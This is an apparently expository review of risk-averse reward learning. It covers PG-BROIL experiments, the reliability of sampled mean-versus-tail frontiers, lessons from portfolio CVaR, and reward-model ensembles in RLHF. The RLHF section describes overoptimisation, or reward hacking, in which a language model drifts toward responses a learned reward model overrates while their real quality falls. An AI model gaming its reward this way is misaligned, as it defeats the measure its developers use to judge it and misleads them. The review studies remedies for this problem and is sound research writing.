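On a straight frontier, an exact planner switches from one end to the other at a single λ, here 1/3. With the published gradient, the policies should switch at λ ≈ 0.59 instead. Each of the seven hypotheses has probability 1/7, far more than the tail share of 0.05, so the formula erroneously multiplies the tail term by (1/7)/0.05, or about 2.9. This error changes which λ produces each policy, but the policies stay on the frontier. In Pointmass, the corresponding multiplier is 1.25.

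Pointmass is closer to the parcel robot. A simulated point with drag and random disturbances has to reach a goal, and grey regions lie in the way. Crossing them is favourable on average but occasionally disastrous. This description and the table above follow the paper's text, but the printed reward formula has a minus sign in front of the uncertain term, which would make −500 the best case. At high λ the trained robot cut straight through. At λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the grey region, and at low λ it took a longer path that avoided the region almost entirely, with a better tail return and a lower mean.

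The partial avoidance at λ = 0.45 is a sign of incomplete training unless the distance penalty is large enough to justify entering the grey region. Each step there adds 5 to the mean return and subtracts 500 from the tail return. If distance didn't matter, an exact planner would enter only for λ above 500/505, or about 0.99. At λ = 0.45, it would enter only where going around adds more than about 270 in distance penalty for each grey step avoided. This is possible on a large map, because the printed formula squares the distance to the goal and applies the penalty at every step.

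Reacher is a two-jointed arm that has to bring its tip to a target on a table. The red region represents an area where the arm might, but probably won't, break something. Javed and colleagues report that the arm entered this region less often as λ fell. They give no frontier for this task, so the experiment shows that behaviour changed but not how much expected return the caution gave up. Under the prior, again ignoring distance, the exact switching point is λ = 2/3.4 ≈ 0.59, compared with 0.99 for Pointmass.

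This task may also explain why Javed and colleagues found that λ had little or no effect at α of 0.8 or less. Below 0.8, the worst fifth of the probability (the −2 and 0 hypotheses) no longer fills the tail, so a small part of the +2 hypothesis has to make up the rest, but the published formula counts all of that hypothesis. All three hypotheses then have the same factor, so λ changes the size of each update but not its direction, and the arm learns to maximise the mean whatever λ is. An exact planner at λ = 0 would avoid the region for any α above 0.7. This explanation of the observed cutoff is only a conjecture, but the formula does give a cutoff at 0.8.

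### A cautious run that wasn't the safest

For exact solutions, lowering λ can never lower the tail return. In Pointmass, however, Javed and colleagues found that the λ = 0.2 policy dominated the λ = 0 policy. Training only for tail return apparently produced a policy with no better tail return and worse performance overall.

The more likely cause of the dominated policy is that the training run failed to find the best policy for its objective. Ties at λ = 0 can make even an exact solver return a dominated policy, but a tie is unlikely here. A robot that stays out of the grey region has the same return under every hypothesis, so among paths that avoid the region, the one with the best tail return also has the best mean. A tie would require a path that enters the region and saves exactly enough distance to make up for the −500.

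Javed and colleagues blame "excessive focus on tail risk" and suspect abrupt changes in which hypotheses contribute to the gradient. At λ = 0, only hypotheses in the tail contribute, and small errors in the estimated returns can move a hypothesis into or out of the tail from one batch to the next. At λ = 0.2, every hypothesis has some influence on every update.

The smooth entropic risk measure gave similar results, and Javed and colleagues describe its stability on CartPole as similar too. This is some evidence against the switch as the main problem, because a smooth measure should then have helped. It isn't decisive, because the dominated policy appeared in Pointmass, not CartPole, and a large η makes the entropic weights nearly as abrupt as the switch. Ordinary variation between training runs could also have put two neighbouring points in the wrong order.

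Later work on risk from chance tries other ways to steady the tail gradient. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* updates the policy with a weighted average of a CVaR gradient and a gradient for value at risk. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a second network to predict the threshold, instead of ranking each batch and keeping the worst samples as an earlier method does. With the tail share held fixed, their version did better in most comparisons. Their gradient still either includes or excludes each sample, so the gain, if it carries over, would come from a threshold that moves gradually. PG-BROIL recomputes σ from scratch on every batch and could use the same idea.

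### Rewards learned from preferences

In the other three experiments the robot had to infer its reward hypotheses, so Javed and colleagues used Bayesian REX, which samples reward functions in proportion to how well they explain people's preferences between pairs of demonstrations. They compared PG-BROIL with five alternatives. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's actions. GAIL trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's, and RAIL is a risk-averse version of GAIL. Preference-based reinforcement learning (PBRL) maximises the single most likely reward function, and Bayesian REX, used on its own, maximises the mean of the posterior.

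TrashBot moves like the Pointmass robot. It should pick up litter, which lies in a white area, and stay out of the surrounding grey area. One author drove the robot by hand to make the demonstrations, and the robot received three preferences between pairs of them. Its reward hypotheses assign weights to being in the white area, being in the grey area and picking up litter. In the preferred demonstrations, the robot also tends to spend more time in the white area, so it is unclear from the preferences whether it should collect litter or merely stay there.

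| Method | Litter collected | Steps in grey area |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 |
| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 |
| PBRL | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 |
| PG-BROIL, λ = 0.8 | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |

These are averages over ten random seeds and 100 test episodes of 100 steps, at α = 0.95. PG-BROIL at λ = 1 also maximises the mean reward, so the Bayesian REX row is in effect another point on the same sweep. Moving from λ = 1 to λ = 0.8 seems to have raised the amount of litter fivefold.

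Much of this gain may come from an easier learning problem rather than from a trade between mean and tail return. Javed and colleagues attribute it to hedging. They found that the mean reward gives about equal weight to litter and to being in the white area, while many individual hypotheses penalise the white area, so a robot can't do well under those by loitering there. But an exact planner for the mean reward wouldn't loiter either, because litter only appears in the white area and the robot can collect both rewards at once. The incentive to do so is small, however. A robot that never leaves the white area collects that reward 100 times per episode, so going from 1.6 to 8.4 pieces of litter raises its return by only about 7%, a difference that a short training run can easily miss. Putting weight on hypotheses that penalise the white area makes litter matter more and gives training a clearer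 signal.

The appendix reports a second set of TrashBot results that doesn't match the first. With the same 200,000 training steps, PG-BROIL collects 9.20 ± 2.19 pieces of litter and spends 2.04 ± 5.94 steps in the grey area, about twenty times as many as in the main table. These figures are averages over 100 test episodes, with no mention of multiple seeds. If each seed counted equally in the main table, the run behind these figures can't have been one of its ten, because it alone would have raised the average number of grey-area steps to at least 0.2. PG-BROIL still collects the most litter in the second set, but it no longer avoids the grey area almost perfectly. GAIL, with 16.4 million training steps, spends only 0.35 steps there in the second set, though it collects just 3.32 pieces of litter.

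The second task uses the Reacher arm again. The arm learned from five preferences between demonstrations in which the uncertain region was never near the target. Javed and colleagues then randomised the target's position, so that the region sometimes lay in the way. Under the posterior, reaching the target was certainly good, but the region's weight ranged from −1 to +1 because the preferences gave no information about it.

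| Method | Steps in uncertain region | Steps at target |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 11.3 ± 27.4 | 39.9 ± 62.3 |
| GAIL | 2.3 ± 1.7 | 5.1 ± 13.0 |
| RAIL | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 4.6 ± 27.0 |
| PBRL | 28.4 ± 37.7 | 16.8 ± 30.4 |
| Bayesian REX | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 94.5 ± 70.1 |
| PG-BROIL, λ = 0.15 | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

Here α was 0.9, and the averages cover three seeds and 100 episodes of 200 steps. Hedging has a clearer role in this task. Both the mean reward and the most likely reward happened to give the region a positive weight, and the two methods that relied on them entered it. PG-BROIL avoided it and spent about as long at the target as Bayesian REX did, with a gap of 7.5 steps against standard deviations of 60 to 70. But the measure favours caution by design, because it counts steps in the region as failures even though nothing in the demonstrations showed that the region was bad.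 If the region had been beneficial, avoiding it would have been a loss.

The third task is the Atari game Boxing, whose own score is the number of hits an agent lands minus the number it takes. Javed and colleagues gave the agent three features, for hitting the opponent, being hit and keeping away, along with three preferences between mediocre demonstrations. The mean and most likely reward functions put a high weight on hitting and did not account for the risk of staying within the opponent's reach. At λ = 0.3 and α = 0.9, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 ± 13.5 over three seeds and 100 episodes. The five other methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7.

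For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues tried several values of λ and reported the best. This favors PG-BROIL for two reasons. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and they chose λ using the score on the true task, which a robot with an uncertain reward wouldn't have. For Reacher, they give λ = 0.15 without saying how they chose it. The Boxing margin is probably too large for selection alone to explain, but its size is uncertain with only three seeds.

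In both tasks with a reported best λ, the best value lies between the extremes, at 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. This is consistent with a frontier on which the mean can only fall as λ falls, because the frontier's mean is an average over the posterior, while the task's score reflects one particular reward. The two values are also far apart, so a setting that works well on one task may not work well on another.

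### One network for the whole curve

Training a separate network for every λ is slow, and it adds noise to the frontier because neighbouring points come from independently trained networks. A single network can instead take the risk setting as an extra input, which is varied during training and chosen when the policy is used. Choi and colleagues published a method of this kind for robot navigation in 2021.

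Liu and colleagues trained a single language model to work across a range of tail shares. The model receives a prompt and a tail share, and learns to improve the average score of the worst responses that make up that share. A small gating network turns the tail share into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention parameters. They trained the model on tail shares of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it on values in between. Training took about 1.08 times as long as a run for one fixed tail share. They also prove, under certain smoothness assumptions, that if the policy is within ε of the best possible score at each trained tail share, and neighbouring trained shares are h apart, then it is within ε + 2Lh of the best possible score everywhere in the range, where L measures how quickly performance can change with the tail share.

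On a benchmark of harmful prompts, with a small model of 70 million parameters, the conditioned model scored 8.54 at a tail share of 0.2 and 9.19 at 0.8. Models trained separately for those settings scored about the same, at 8.58 and 9.21, but so did a single model trained only for the worst tenth of responses, at 8.48 and 9.14. Standard deviations were about 0.2 throughout. These results are weak evidence for conditioning, because when one cautious policy is nearly best at every setting, there is little trade-off to learn. The policies differ more on a task of writing positive film reviews, where the conditioned model scored 0.67 and 0.90 at the two settings, the model trained for the worst tenth scored 0.66 and 0.79, and one trained for the worst nine tenths scored 0.29 and 0.89. The standard deviations over five seeds, around 0.2, are larger than some of these gaps.

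The tail in this work consists of sampled responses under one reward model, so it reflects randomness in the responses rather than uncertainty about the reward. The method also varies the fraction of responses in the tail and has no weight on the mean, and policies trained with different fractions needn't lie on the same frontier. Still, the same technique would suit PG-BROIL. One would draw a λ for each batch, give it to the policy as an input, and use it in the formula for w.

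Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets*, study a drug design problem that more closely resembles reward uncertainty. A molecule has to suit several shapes of the same protein. It gets a score for each shape, and the weights on the shapes are uncertain. The authors trained a generative flow network, which builds objects piece by piece and is meant to produce each one with probability proportional to its reward. The network took as inputs a tail share and a radius for how far the stated weights might be off.

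Their problems were synthetic and small enough to list every candidate, so they could compute errors exactly. A single network's error was 0.37 to 2.7 times that of a perfect sampler with the same sample size. Networks trained for one setting with the same compute did better by a factor of 1.4 to 3.4, so covering the whole family with one network reduces accuracy. To find out why the shared network fell short, they trained a copy directly on the correct answer. In one case the copy's error was 0.44 times the perfect sampler's, compared with 1.7 times for the ordinary network, so the network was large enough and the training was at fault. BROIL's linear program could provide the correct answer for a similar test of PG-BROIL on a small gridworld.

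They also found that results depended on exploration when good candidates were rare. In the hardest case, a network that learned only from its own samples found 17% of the good regions, and mixing in random candidates raised this to 99.8%. PG-BROIL likewise learns only from the current policy's trajectories, so if the parcel robot stops trying Edge early in training, it won't discover that Edge improves worst-case return for a small loss of expected return, and the knee will be missing from its curve.

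Their construction applies CVaR to each candidate's scores, whereas BROIL applies it to the policy's average return. Scoring candidates one at a time gives no credit for hedges like the coin toss in the two-button machine.

For one-step decisions, there is a simpler way to avoid retraining. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) trains one network to estimate the reward and risk of each action, then chooses actions with probabilities that depend on the estimated reward minus λ times the estimated risk. Here λ is the weight on risk, so a higher λ is more cautious, and changing it changes the policy immediately. In a task of picking one of six stocks, where the risk is the chance of picking the worst, raising λ can increase the measured risk as well as reduce it. The method corrects for this by estimating the largest error over all values of λ and adding it to every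 risk estimate before choosing λ. In longer tasks, the best current action depends on how cautious the policy will be later, and estimates made for one λ don't carry over to another.

Other recent methods use reward uncertainty without tracing a frontier. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy on a distribution of reward functions so that it takes the best actions under each function in proportion to that function's probability. When an ensemble of noisy judges scored a language model's mathematics, this was more robust than ordinary training and than methods that act on a pessimistic combination of the judges. The method does not aim to hedge. The parcel robot would take Through nine times in ten and Detour once, because each is best under one hypothesis, and would never take Edge, which is best under neither. Its mean return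 would be 4.9 and its tail return −35.6 at α = 0.9, whereas mixing Through with a little Edge gives the same tail return and a mean of 4.97.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead reduces an action's reward when human annotators disagree about it, and trains on the result. This takes little extra computation because training still uses only one reward function. But the discount applies to each action separately, so it can't account for two disputed actions that may offset each other. In the two-button machine, it would discount both buttons equally and leave the robot no reason to alternate.

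## Can a plotted frontier be trusted?

Both coordinates of every point on a plotted frontier are estimates. The planner usually computes them from reward functions sampled from the agent's posterior, and the sample may be too small to describe the tail. The planner also uses the same sample to choose the policies, which makes them look better than they are. If the posterior is wrong, drawing more samples from it won't correct the estimates.

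### How many hypotheses are in the tail

With N equally likely samples, the tail holds (1 − α)N of them. Brown and colleagues had 20 reward functions in the tail for the factory problem and 100 for the gridworld. Javed and colleagues ran 20,000 steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo to infer rewards from preferences but kept only 20 samples. Their tail therefore held two reward functions for Reacher and Boxing and one for TrashBot.

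A short list of sampled hypotheses can miss one. A hypothesis with a probability of 5% is absent from 20 independent draws 36% of the time (0.95 to the power 20), and changing λ or α cannot correct for this. The Pointmass task has such a hypothesis, the −500 penalty for the grey region. Javed and colleagues listed it explicitly with its probability, so the robot always took it into account. If they had drawn 20 samples from the same prior, the list would have contained no penalty worse than −40 in about a third of runs. It takes 90 draws to bring the chance of missing a 5% hypothesis below 1%.

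For the parcel robot, the number of times that holes come up in 20 draws determines the whole curve at α = 0.9:

| Draws with holes, out of 20 | Chance | Frontier the planner computes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | Through alone |
| 1 | 27% | All three routes, with a 2.5-fold rise in the exchange rate at Edge |
| 2 | 29% | All three routes, with a 14-fold rise at Edge |
| 3 | 19% | Edge and Detour |
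| 4 or more | 13% | Detour alone |

With 20 draws, the planner gets the true frontier only if exactly two of them have holes, so it gets a wrong one about 71% of the time. With 2,000 draws, the sampled probability of holes is usually within 0.7 percentage points of 10%, but about 22% of the time it exceeds 10.5% and Through drops off the frontier. This does little harm, since Through and Edge have nearly equal means at that point. But a planner shouldn't read much into the exact sharpness of the knee, which is very sensitive to this probability.

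Tail returns are also noisy when no hypothesis is missing. Take the one-decision version of the factory, where doing nothing has an exponentially distributed cost with a mean of 1. The table compares the true tail return with what a planner would estimate from independent samples:

| Samples | α | Samples in the tail | True tail return | Average estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
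| 2,000 | 0.99 | 20 | −5.61 | −5.58 | 0.31 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 100 | −4.00 | −3.99 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 2 | −3.30 | −3.10 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1 | −4.00 | −3.60 | 1.26 |

With 2,000 samples the error is around 5%, which is tolerable. With 20 samples at α = 0.95 it is around 30%, and the estimate is also too favourable on average.

Twenty samples provide little information about how reward weights vary together, which determines how much hedging helps. In one TrashBot run, Javed and colleagues found a correlation of −0.46 between the weight on the white area and the weight on litter, and used it to explain why the robot could confuse the two goals. If the 20 samples are independent, the usual 95% interval for that correlation is about −0.75 to −0.02.

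Samples from a Markov chain aren't fully independent, because each step starts from the previous one. For the gridworld, Brown and colleagues discarded the first 500 steps and then kept every fifth, which reduces the dependence but may not remove it. If the correlation between neighbouring samples were still 0.5 and fell geometrically with distance, 2,000 samples would estimate an average only as well as about 670 independent ones. One of the paper's four referees at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020 asked how such approximations affect the optimised policy. The published paper describes the method as a sample average approximation, a standard technique with known finite-sample properties, but gives no error bars for its frontiers.

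### Why the planner's own score is too high

Let $F(\pi)$ be the soft-robust objective of policy π under the full posterior, and let $\hat F(\pi)$ be its value on the sampled list. The planner picks $\hat\pi$, the policy with the highest $\hat F$, while the best choice would have been $\pi^*$, the policy with the highest $F$. Averaging over all the lists the planner might have drawn,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat F(\hat\pi)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\hat F(\pi^*)] \;\ge\; F(\pi^*) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[F(\hat\pi)].$$

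The first inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as any other policy on every list. The last holds because no policy scores higher than $\pi^*$ under the full posterior.

The middle one arises because tail return is defined as a maximum over the threshold σ. For any σ fixed in advance, the sampled value is right on average, but choosing the best σ for each list can only raise it. So the estimates in the table above were too favourable even though nobody had optimised a policy.

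So on average, the planner's score is too high and the policy it chooses is worse than the best one. Both gaps can be large. Suppose the parcel robot maximizes only tail return (λ = 0, α = 0.9) and draws 20 samples. If holes appear in at least one sample, it takes Detour and correctly estimates a tail return of 4. In the 12% of cases where holes never appear, it takes Through and estimates 10, when the true tail return is −40. Its estimate averages 4.7 and the true tail return of its choice averages −1.3, while always taking Detour would give 4.

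The remedy is to plot the policies using fresh samples that weren't used to choose them. Keeping σ at the value found on the original list makes the check stricter, because any σ other than the best one gives a lower value, so the tail term is on average no higher than the true tail return. Evaluating a policy on fresh samples takes little computation when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because its return under a new hypothesis is its feature counts multiplied by the new weights. For TrashBot, the chain had already produced thousands of samples that Javed and colleagues didn't use for training.

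Brown and colleagues score their policies on posterior samples and don't mention drawing new ones for this. If they reused the 2,000 samples from the optimisation, BROIL had an extra advantage over the two older methods it was compared with, because only BROIL optimises its score on those samples. The advantage is probably negligible, because there were 100 samples in the tail and only two colours to learn about.

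### Evidence from finance

Investors have had this problem for decades. A portfolio's return in a given month is a sum of asset returns weighted by holdings, just as a policy's return is a sum of feature weights weighted by feature counts. Each month of data corresponds to a sampled reward function.

Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009) measured the optimism in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*. They simulated three markets with five assets each, using averages and covariances from 299 months of real stock index returns. Returns were normally distributed in one market, and the other two had a 5% chance each month of a crash that hit every asset. A simulated investor saw 50, 200 or 400 months of returns and picked the portfolio with the lowest CVaR for a given expected return. Because the markets were simulated, they could also calculate the portfolio's true CVaR. They repeated this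 50 times for each setting.

The table gives the ranges for a target return of 40 basis points (0.4%) a month, assuming the investor knows the true mean returns. CVaR is in basis points of loss, so lower is better.

| Market | Months of data | CVaR the investor calculates | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 171–588 | 621–942 |
| Normal | 400 | 484–692 | 612–709 |
| Crashes with an exponential tail | 50 | 1,053–4,957 | 2,736–10,610 |
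| Crashes with an exponential tail | 400 | 1,904–3,940 | 2,728–3,388 |
| Crashes with a power-law tail | 50 | 469–916 | 1,123–1,778 |
| Crashes with a power-law tail | 400 | 846–1,288 | 1,112–1,299 |

In the normal market with 50 months of data, the largest tail loss that any of the 50 investors expected was smaller than the smallest that any of them actually faced. Lim and colleagues used a level of 99%, and 1% of 50 months is half a month, so these investors were judging the tail by their single worst month. The TrashBot planner also judges the tail by a single worst case. Randomly chosen portfolios showed the same bias to a lesser degree, which confirms that optimisation makes it worse.

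Minimising variance instead gave more reliable portfolios. With 50 months of data, their true CVaR was 613–691 in the normal market and 2,721–2,992 in the market with exponential crashes. Variance is calculated from every month, while CVaR uses only the worst months. But with 400 months of data, power-law crashes and no target return, minimising CVaR gave a narrower range of true CVaR (988–1,177) than minimising variance (980–1,580).

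The amount of data needed depends on the number of assets. In *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015) used methods from statistical physics, checked by simulation, to calculate how far the chosen portfolio's true CVaR exceeds the lowest possible. For CVaR at the 97.5% level, limiting the excess to 10% takes 35 observations per asset, and limiting it to 5% takes 72. With 100 assets, that means 3,500 observations for 10% and 7,200 for 5%, or almost 29 years of daily data for the latter.

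These figures assume many assets with independent, normal returns and no limit on how much of an asset an investor may buy or sell short, which makes the errors worse. If one asset happens to beat another in every observed month, selling the second short to buy the first appears to offer unlimited profit without risk. As the amount of data shrinks, the calculated tail loss falls to zero while the true tail loss grows without bound. The same can't happen with a policy, because its occupancies are never negative and have a fixed total.

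Caccioli and colleagues' figures can still serve as a rough guide for reward functions, with features in place of assets. At α = 0.95, an error of 10% requires 24 observations per asset, and an error of 5% requires 47. Brown and colleagues' gridworld had 1,000 samples for each of its two colours, far more than enough. TrashBot had 20 samples for three features, or fewer than seven each, which would put the error between 25% and 50%. If every action in every cell of a 60-by-60 grid had its own unknown reward, an error of 5% would require about 680,000 samples for the 14,400 unknowns.

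Caccioli and colleagues also find that at α = 1, where only the worst outcome counts, the solution is infinitely sensitive to small changes in the data. A planner whose tail contains only one sample is in practice solving this problem, even if its nominal α is below 1.

Older studies of variance-based frontiers found the same pattern. Broadie found, in *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters*, that the estimated frontier overstates the returns investors will get. *The Distribution of the Sample Minimum-Variance Frontier* describes a 1981 experiment with twenty stocks in which splitting the money equally could do significantly better than a portfolio optimised on the sample. In *Is the Efficient Frontier Efficient?*, Scheel, Blatcher and colleagues recomputed frontiers on resampled data and found that the portfolios' composition varied greatly. When they followed portfolios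 through different historical periods, those on the frontier were not clearly better than those off it.

Unlike an investor, who can't get more historical data, an agent can keep drawing samples from its posterior for as long as it has computer time. Reward learning can therefore mostly avoid having too few samples in the tail and producing optimistic estimates. If a published frontier has only one or two samples in its tail, that is usually because the researchers chose not to draw more.

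### When the posterior is wrong

Drawing more samples approximates the posterior more accurately but doesn't make the posterior itself more accurate. Tail return is computed only from the reward functions on the sampled list, so it gives no lower bound on a route's return under any other. Suppose Detour crosses a newly planted flower bed and the owner would score that trip at −100. If none of the parcel robot's hypotheses includes a penalty for crossing flowers, Detour returns 4 under all of them. Its tail return is then 4 at every α, on the original list and any new one, and it looks like the only route without risk.

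Such gaps arise easily when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because an omitted feature has zero weight under every hypothesis. Brown and colleagues argue that linearity isn't necessarily restrictive, since the features can be arbitrarily complex. That is true, but the designer still has to choose features that capture everything relevant to the reward.

The model of the demonstrator can also be wrong. Suppose the robot started with even odds on holes and harmless grass, then watched one earlier choice between two actions. The action the demonstrator took was better by 0.22 if the grass was harmless and worse by 0.22 if it hid holes. At β = 10, this makes harmless grass nine times as likely as holes, which gives the usual 10%. Other values of β turn the same observation into different frontiers at α = 0.9:

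| Assumed β | Probability of holes | Frontier | Edge (mean, tail) | Detour (mean, tail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | Detour alone | 3.0, −6 | 4, 4 |
| 10 | 10% | All three routes | 4.8, −6 | 4, 4 |
| 20 | 1.2% | Through and Edge | 5.9, 4.5 | 4, 4 |

At β = 20 even the most cautious planner rejects Detour, because Edge dominates it. We can't tell from the single observation which β is right.

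More demonstrations don't necessarily help. The standard model treats each choice as independent evidence, so if the demonstrator crosses the grass ten times out of habit, the odds against holes become 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, to one. Holes then make up practically none of the tail at any α that people use.

Brown and colleagues report that a range of β values gave very similar results in their gridworld, although a large β changed the λ = 0 policy in one state. This check is useful, but it compares posteriors with each other, not with a true reward.

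Two of the NeurIPS referees raised the problem of a misspecified prior. One called its handling the key issue. The other said that the method seemed to rely heavily on the quality of the prior or posterior, and asked for a theoretical or empirical account of what happens when it is wrong. The first referee also praised the experiments for not committing to one true reward function, but without one, the experiments can't show how the method performs when the prior is wrong. Later tests by Javed and colleagues on known task scores, such as hits in Boxing, provide some evidence, but they cover three tasks and don't test a deliberate range of errors.

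The published BROIL paper suggests two ways to make the posterior more robust but tests neither. One is robust Bayesian analysis, which examines how conclusions change across a set of priors. The other is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that tolerates a few bad demonstrations. Brown and colleagues also say that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety. It protects against the agent's uncertainty over its *learned* version of the demonstrator's reward, and they note that financial systems that use risk-sensitive measures still sometimes fail.

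### What the remedies cost in caution

If no more samples are available, the planner can widen the tail. With 20 hypotheses, lowering α from 0.95 to 0.8 puts four in the tail instead of one, but it also dilutes the rare, severe hypotheses that the tail was supposed to guard against. Widening the tail doesn't save much data either. In Caccioli and colleagues' analysis, an error of 5% requires 72 observations per asset at the 97.5% level and still requires 26 at 70%.

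Another option is to fit a smooth distribution to the returns and calculate the tail from that. Kondor, Caccioli and colleagues (2015), in *Contour map of estimation error for Expected Shortfall*, note that with a normal distribution, about two observations per asset seem enough to estimate the holdings with a 10% error, whereas using the data directly takes 40 per asset. They call this a dangerous illusion, because real market losses have fatter tails, which are as hard to estimate as CVaR itself. The parcel robot would make the same mistake if it fitted a normal distribution to the returns of Through, because it would estimate a tail return of about −21 when the actual one is −40.

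Penalising extreme solutions also reduces the noise. But Kondor and colleagues argue that a penalty strong enough to stabilise the portfolio also suppresses most of the information in the data, so it might be better to ask an expert. Strongly penalising a robot for departing from the demonstrator would have a similar effect, with the demonstrator as the expert.

Guarding against a wrong posterior sacrifices more expected return. One method, from robust Bayesian analysis, gives the posterior a weight of 1 − ε and lets an adversary place the remaining ε on any reward function in some larger set. If ε is at least 1 − α, the adversary can fill the whole tail, and tail return becomes the strict worst case over that set. At α = 0.95, a doubt of 5% is enough to make the robot again refuse to cross an unfamiliar patch of floor.

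Smaller doubts can have large effects too. Suppose the demonstrator has often taken Detour, so the robot trusts its return of 4, but the adversary may set the return of Through or Edge to −100. With ε = 0.02, Edge's mean falls from 4.8 to 2.7 and its tail return from −6 to about −25, while Through's mean falls to 2.9. Detour now dominates both and is the only point left on the frontier. The same happens for any ε above about 0.01. The −100 is as much a guess as the prior was, and a less negative value would have left Edge on the frontier.

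A less demanding precaution is to recompute the frontier under several plausible posteriors and look for a policy that does acceptably under all of them. In the β table, Detour and Edge are each on the frontier in two of the three rows. In the row where Detour is off the frontier, it falls short of Edge by 1.9 in the mean and 0.5 in the tail. Edge is off the frontier at β = 5, where it falls short of Detour by 1 in the mean and 10 in the tail. Someone unsure about β might therefore choose Detour and accept the lower mean. This method covers only the mistakes that somebody thought to vary, so the robot would still drive over the flowers at every β in the table.

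## How is the trade-off traced for language models?

A language model faces a one-step version of the problem, in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. Nobody can write down a reward function for good answers, so developers usually learn one from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. The reward model gives response y to prompt x a score r(x, y). The standard assumption is that people prefer the first of two responses with probability

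$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Like the demonstrator model in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, this allows for occasional mistakes. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, often with PPO, the algorithm Javed and colleagues used for most of their robots.

Too much training on a learned reward model's score pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model overrates, so the score keeps rising while their real quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking, and most of the cautious methods in this literature are meant to prevent it.

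### An ensemble as a rough posterior

A reward model represents one hypothesis about the reward function. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the most common way to represent uncertainty about the reward function is an ensemble of reward models. In the simplest kind, developers train the same network several times with different random seeds.

Giving each member equal probability turns the ensemble into a crude reward posterior. Unlike Bayesian REX's samples, the members are all trained to find the best fit and differ only because of randomness in training. Ensembles are also small, and with five members, tail return equals the minimum at any α of 0.8 or more. That may be why work on ensembles mostly uses the minimum instead of CVaR.

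Preferences also don't determine the zero point of the reward for each prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices but makes the minimum over an ensemble meaningless, just as adding 12 to every return under the holes hypothesis changed the parcel robot's most cautious route. They fix the zero point with a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. One could also subtract the starting model's average score on each prompt, which would be the equivalent of baseline regret.

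### Minimum, spread and distance from the start

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the members' scores for a response: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus c times the variance between members. They write λ for c, but here λ is still the weight on the mean.

RLHF already had another cautious setting, the penalty for leaving the starting model. Standard training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. (This β has nothing to do with confidence in a demonstrator.)

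Coste and colleagues needed to know the true reward to measure overoptimisation, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on pairs of responses labelled by this "gold" model. In one version they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree on about that share of pairs. They then optimised a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against each ensemble, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score.

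With n up to 12,500 and reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% with noisy labels. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not. The advantage of caution is much smaller when measured by win rate. Against single reward models, the mean won on 57.8% of prompts, the minimum on 58.3% and the variance penalty on 58.2%. Caution seems to matter more with PPO. With the smallest reward models and noisy labels, the mean's win rate was 50.8%, compared with 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance penalty, with standard deviations of 3 to 4 points.

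PPO also needed a small distance penalty. With β = 0.01, both cautious rules prevented overoptimisation without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which reduced its gold score significantly. The cautious rules helped because training on the mean evidently moves the language model towards responses that only some members rate highly. Under noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of c = 0.1. Most reasonable values of c worked about equally well, so these experiments show little trade-off as c varies.

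Unlike the other two settings, the distance penalty doesn't depend on uncertainty about the reward, so it discourages a certain improvement as much as a doubtful one. It also adds a third aim, staying close to the starting policy, so even a perfectly trained language model won't lie on the frontier of mean against tail return. For example, suppose the parcel robot starts out taking each route a third of the time and trains at α = 0.9 and λ = 0.95 with a penalty of β = 1. The best policy for this objective takes Through on 11% of trips, Edge on 50% and Detour on 39%, with a mean of 4.51 and a tail return of −5.9. A robot that takes Edge on 99% of trips and Detour on the rest has the same tail return and a higher mean, 4.79.

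*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) drops this third aim. It fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic, then trains the language model on it without a distance penalty. If the reward model can represent the true reward, the method is guaranteed to match policies that the preference data cover well, but not others.

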